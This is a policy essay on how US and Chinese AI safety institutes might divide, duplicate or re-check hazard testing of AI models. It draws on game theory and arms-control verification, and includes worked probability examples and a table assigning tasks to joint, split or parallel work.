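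Castro would begin with shared tracking of incidents and weaknesses, then move to joint red-teaming under academic or multilateral bodies, with strict protection for intellectual property. He would leave cars, biased algorithms and privacy to each country, because failures in those areas mostly affect the country where they happen. He claims that none of the shared work requires trust. This is nearly true of incident reports, but a joint red team that finds a way to break a model's safeguards learns a working attack, and the visiting researchers would still know it whatever contract they had signed. Castro does not say whose models the teams would attack. Open-weight models would be the obvious choice, because each side can already attack them alone.

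Xiao divides the agenda into misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social effects such as harm to children and lost jobs. She considers misuse the best place for early cooperation. For example, the two governments could list kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI. For malfunctions, she wants the working group to cover test methods, incident reports and release practices. In May, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) had also called for joint discussions of safety testing. Asia Society warns that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can act on what such a group finds.

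Xiao and Sheehan disagree about the politics of cooperation. Xiao thinks technical cooperation needs a better atmosphere, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Sheehan wants to keep safety separate from chip controls, and thinks the Americans should walk away if China offers better safety in return for chips. Sheehan's argument about bargaining is better, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will probably test them badly. But Xiao is right that timing matters. She notes that Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after Kimi K3's release in July, and in September he led the American side of the talks.

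The Chinese scholars also disagree about which countries should take part in AI governance. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a CICIR essay which argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that AI governance must not become a closed club and has to include the Global South. Sun's plan falls between these positions. It starts with the two countries' understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, extends it to Britain, France and Russia, and then takes it to the United Nations.

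American think-tanks have made similar suggestions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes exchanging testing protocols and red-teaming techniques for a short list of dangers, including AI errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants the two governments to define what threat would be serious enough to make them slow down. Bessent had already said at a public event on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

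Sheehan, Castro and Xiao do not explain who would be responsible if a shared test missed a danger. This is fairly clear under Sheehan's plan, because each government remains responsible for its own systems, but joint red-teaming would need a rule for assigning responsibility.

### The case for sharing nothing

The risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe also make a reasonable case against any sharing. China is short of advanced chips, so a technique that saves computing power helps it more than it helps the United States. American testers know more about some dangerous capabilities, so they would teach more than they learned. Current American policy leans against sharing. China Focus notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

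Refusing to share protects only what is still secret, and researchers in both countries publish a great deal of safety work. Knowledge has also travelled in both directions. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company. China gained talent from the laboratory, but other countries also benefited from its research. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere.

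Americans also use Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an analyst's figure that Chinese models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American customers may be harmed if a Chinese developer does not know how to find a dangerous flaw. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) says that neither government will be able to manage the misuse of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) on its own.

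The case for secrecy is therefore strong for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge and for research that saves computing power, but weak for definitions and incident reports. It does little to settle how to divide tests of public models, because the two sides have few secrets to protect there but still have to decide whether to rely on each other's results.

### Twenty hazards and two institutes

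An invented example shows what an American and a Chinese institute would gain and risk by relying on each other. Suppose that an open-weight model has 20 hazards, such as the ability to help with a particular kind of attack. Each institute can run only ten tests, and each test looks for one hazard and finds it 80% of the time. Neither institute knows beforehand that the model has all 20 hazards, so each could believe a report that one is absent.

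Suppose two institutes can each test for ten of 20 hazards, and each test has an independent 80% chance of finding its hazard. If the institutes split the list, they find 20 × 0.8 = 16 hazards on average. If they test for the same ten, both miss a given hazard 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they find 9.6 of those ten on average, but nobody tests for the other ten.

Suppose the Chinese institute hides everything it finds and reports that the model is clear of the ten hazards it tested for. (The American institute could do the same.) The Americans then know of only the eight hazards they found themselves, the same as if they had worked alone, while the Chinese institute knows of 16. The Americans also have ten false assurances, and may let hospitals or banks use the model because of them.

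| Arrangement | Hazards tested | Hazards the Americans know about | Hazards wrongly reported clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, both honest | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Both test the same ten, both honest | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Split, Chinese institute hides its finds | 20 | 8 | 10 by the Chinese institute, 2 by the American one |
| Split, both honest, four tests used for re-checks | 16 | 13.4 | 2.6 |

Duplication would expose such crude cheating. An honest institute would miss all ten hazards only about once in ten million attempts, so once the Americans had found eight of the hazards themselves, they would know something was wrong.

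A careful cheat would hide only some of the hazards it finds. Suppose it hides five of eight, and the Americans re-check each of its ten reports with a probability of one in five. Their test detects a hazard 80% of the time, so their chance of exposing any particular hidden hazard is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The chance that all five stay hidden is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the Americans expose at least one about 58% of the time. If they instead re-check exactly two of the ten reports, chosen at random, this rises to 66%. If they choose the two at random from the seven reports marked "clear", it rises to 84%, because they no longer re-check hazards the other side has already admitted.

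When the Americans find a hazard that the other institute did not report, they cannot tell whether it missed the hazard or concealed it. Under the one-in-five rule, an honest institute that missed two of its ten hazards would have at least one miss exposed 29% of the time. A cheating institute that missed two and concealed others would have at least one report contradicted 70% of the time. Someone who at first thought cheating and honesty equally likely should put the chance of cheating at about 71% after one round with a contradiction. One contradiction is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor reason to leave the arrangement. If contradictions turned up in three separate rounds, the chance of cheating would be about 93%.

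Re-checking also uses up tests. If each institute uses two of its ten tests to check the other's reports, together they cover 16 hazards instead of 20 and find 12.8 on the first attempt. The four re-checks find about 0.6 more, for a total of 13.4. The partners therefore find two to three fewer hazards than they would without re-checking, unless they can pay for four extra tests.

They could instead both test the four worst hazards and split the other 12. This also uses four tests on repeats and finds 13.4 hazards. It repeats the tests where a mistake would do the most harm, but a cheat that knew the list could lie about everything else. Partners with enough tests should do both, repeating tests of the worst hazards and of a few others chosen at random.

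All these figures assume that the two institutes miss hazards independently. If both use the same prompts and tools, they will tend to miss the same ones. If they miss exactly the same ones, duplication finds only eight of ten hazards instead of 9.6. But using the same method also makes a contradiction between their results much better evidence of cheating, because an honest tester would have got the same result. Re-checkers should try the partner's method first, to see whether its report was truthful, and then their own, to look for hazards that method missed.

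### Effort that nobody can see

An institute can also produce a false "clear" by not trying very hard. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies partners who produce something together when nobody can see how much each contributed. It proves that if the partners split all the proceeds, no split gets every partner to work as hard as would be best for the team.

For example, suppose two partners choose efforts a and b, which produce an output of a + b and cost them a²/2 and b²/2 respectively. The team does best if each partner chooses an effort of 1, where the last bit of work costs exactly what it adds. But with equal shares, each partner receives only half of what its work adds, so it chooses an effort of ½ and output falls from 2 to 1. Giving all the output to one partner would raise that partner's effort to 1 but reduce the other's to 0. In Holmström's solution, an outsider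 takes the proceeds whenever output falls below 2, so both partners lose heavily if either one slacks.

Only part of this applies to states sharing safety tests, because both states can use the same discovery in full, whereas money has to be divided. A state also has its own reasons to test a system that its people use, as the Soviet Union had when it tested polio vaccine. States are still likely to do too little, because each ignores what its work is worth to the other. If finding a hazard is worth V to each state, a test with an 80% chance of finding it is worth 0.8V to the state that runs it and 1.6V to the two together. Neither state will run a test that costs more than 0.8V, even when the two together would gain from it. The problem is worst for hazards that mainly threaten the other state.

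Holmström's result also assumes that partners cannot tell their contributions apart, so it fits joint work better than split work. In joint work, a mixed team signs one report and each side can blame the other's members. With separate reports, if the Chinese institute clears a hazard that later causes damage, everyone knows whose report was wrong, though nobody can easily tell whether the miss came from laziness, bad luck or deceit.

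Planting known hazards would help detect lazy testing. If a neutral laboratory hid three among the ten, an institute that worked properly would miss all three less than 1% of the time. A dishonest institute could still report the planted hazards and hide the real ones.

Holmström's outsider, who can fine the partners, clearly has no equivalent here, since nobody can fine both Washington and Beijing. His partners also do nothing worse than shirk, while a rival may benefit if the other side does not know about a hazard. A state that discovers an AI model's new way of breaking into computers might prefer to use it rather than share it.

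### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can see that its rival is keeping to them. But monitoring that shows this may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit. A deal is possible only if an inspector can be reassured without seeing more than the inspected state can safely show. Coe and Vaynman think that monitoring often has to reveal more than is safe, and find evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

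Russia's refusal to admit Americans to its warhead plants fits this argument well. Parallel AI safety work mostly avoids the problem, because neither side has promised anything that the other needs to check. That makes Sheehan's proposal easier to accept but limits how far anyone can rely on it. When work is split, however, each side has to decide whether to believe the other's reports.

For open-weight models, m is usually below s, because the model is already public and a re-check reveals little more than the test itself. Closed models are much harder to re-check. A foreign tester trying to confirm that one cannot help with an attack would want to examine it with its safeguards off and read the records of earlier tests. That access could reveal methods worth stealing. An arms inspector cannot take a missile home, but anyone who obtained a model's weights could copy the whole system.

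Better tools can reduce what an inspector needs to see. The Open Skies Treaty limited the sensors inspectors could use, and the rules adopted after the 1988 nuclear tests let the host block part of the signal. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. Rivals could use such a system only if it protected the developer's model weights as well as the tester's questions, and if both governments trusted the hardware. Jointly developed verification methods could help meet these conditions.

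Coe and Vaynman's argument is also about arms limits, where a state may fear defeat if its rival cheats. Most AI tests have lower stakes. For example, a government can act on a warning about fraud that is probably accurate, without the certainty it would want before dismantling weapons.

### Dividing the work task by task

Putting these arguments together gives different answers for different tasks.

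| Task | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, incident thresholds and report formats | Joint work | Both sides need the same text, and little in it is secret |
| Research into why tests give wrong results | Joint work | Useful to both, with few dangerous details |
| The worst hazards in open-weight models | Cross-testing, with both testing the same hazards | A false "clear" would do the most harm |
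| Routine faults in different languages | Split work, with random re-checks | Expertise differs, and a miss usually does limited damage |
| Weapons and hacking tests of closed models | Parallel work | Each side tests its own models and compares only broad methods and thresholds |
| Methods for verifying claims about computing | Joint design, separate manufacture | Each side can inspect the design and build its own copy |
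| Large shared computing clusters | None for now | Partners could too easily use them to build models |

In the 1970s, American and Soviet engineers designed the docking rings for their spacecraft together but manufactured them separately. Doing the same with AI safety equipment would reduce the danger of sabotage, because neither government would have to install equipment that the other had built.

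Language testing is the only work in the table that should be split. A Chinese institute could test a model in Mandarin and Cantonese, and an American one in English and Spanish. Each would publish its prompts and a sample of the answers, so that a third country with speakers of Mandarin and English, such as Singapore, could re-check a few answers. If the institutes did this well for a year, they would have a record of how often each had been wrong, and could decide whether to divide more dangerous work.
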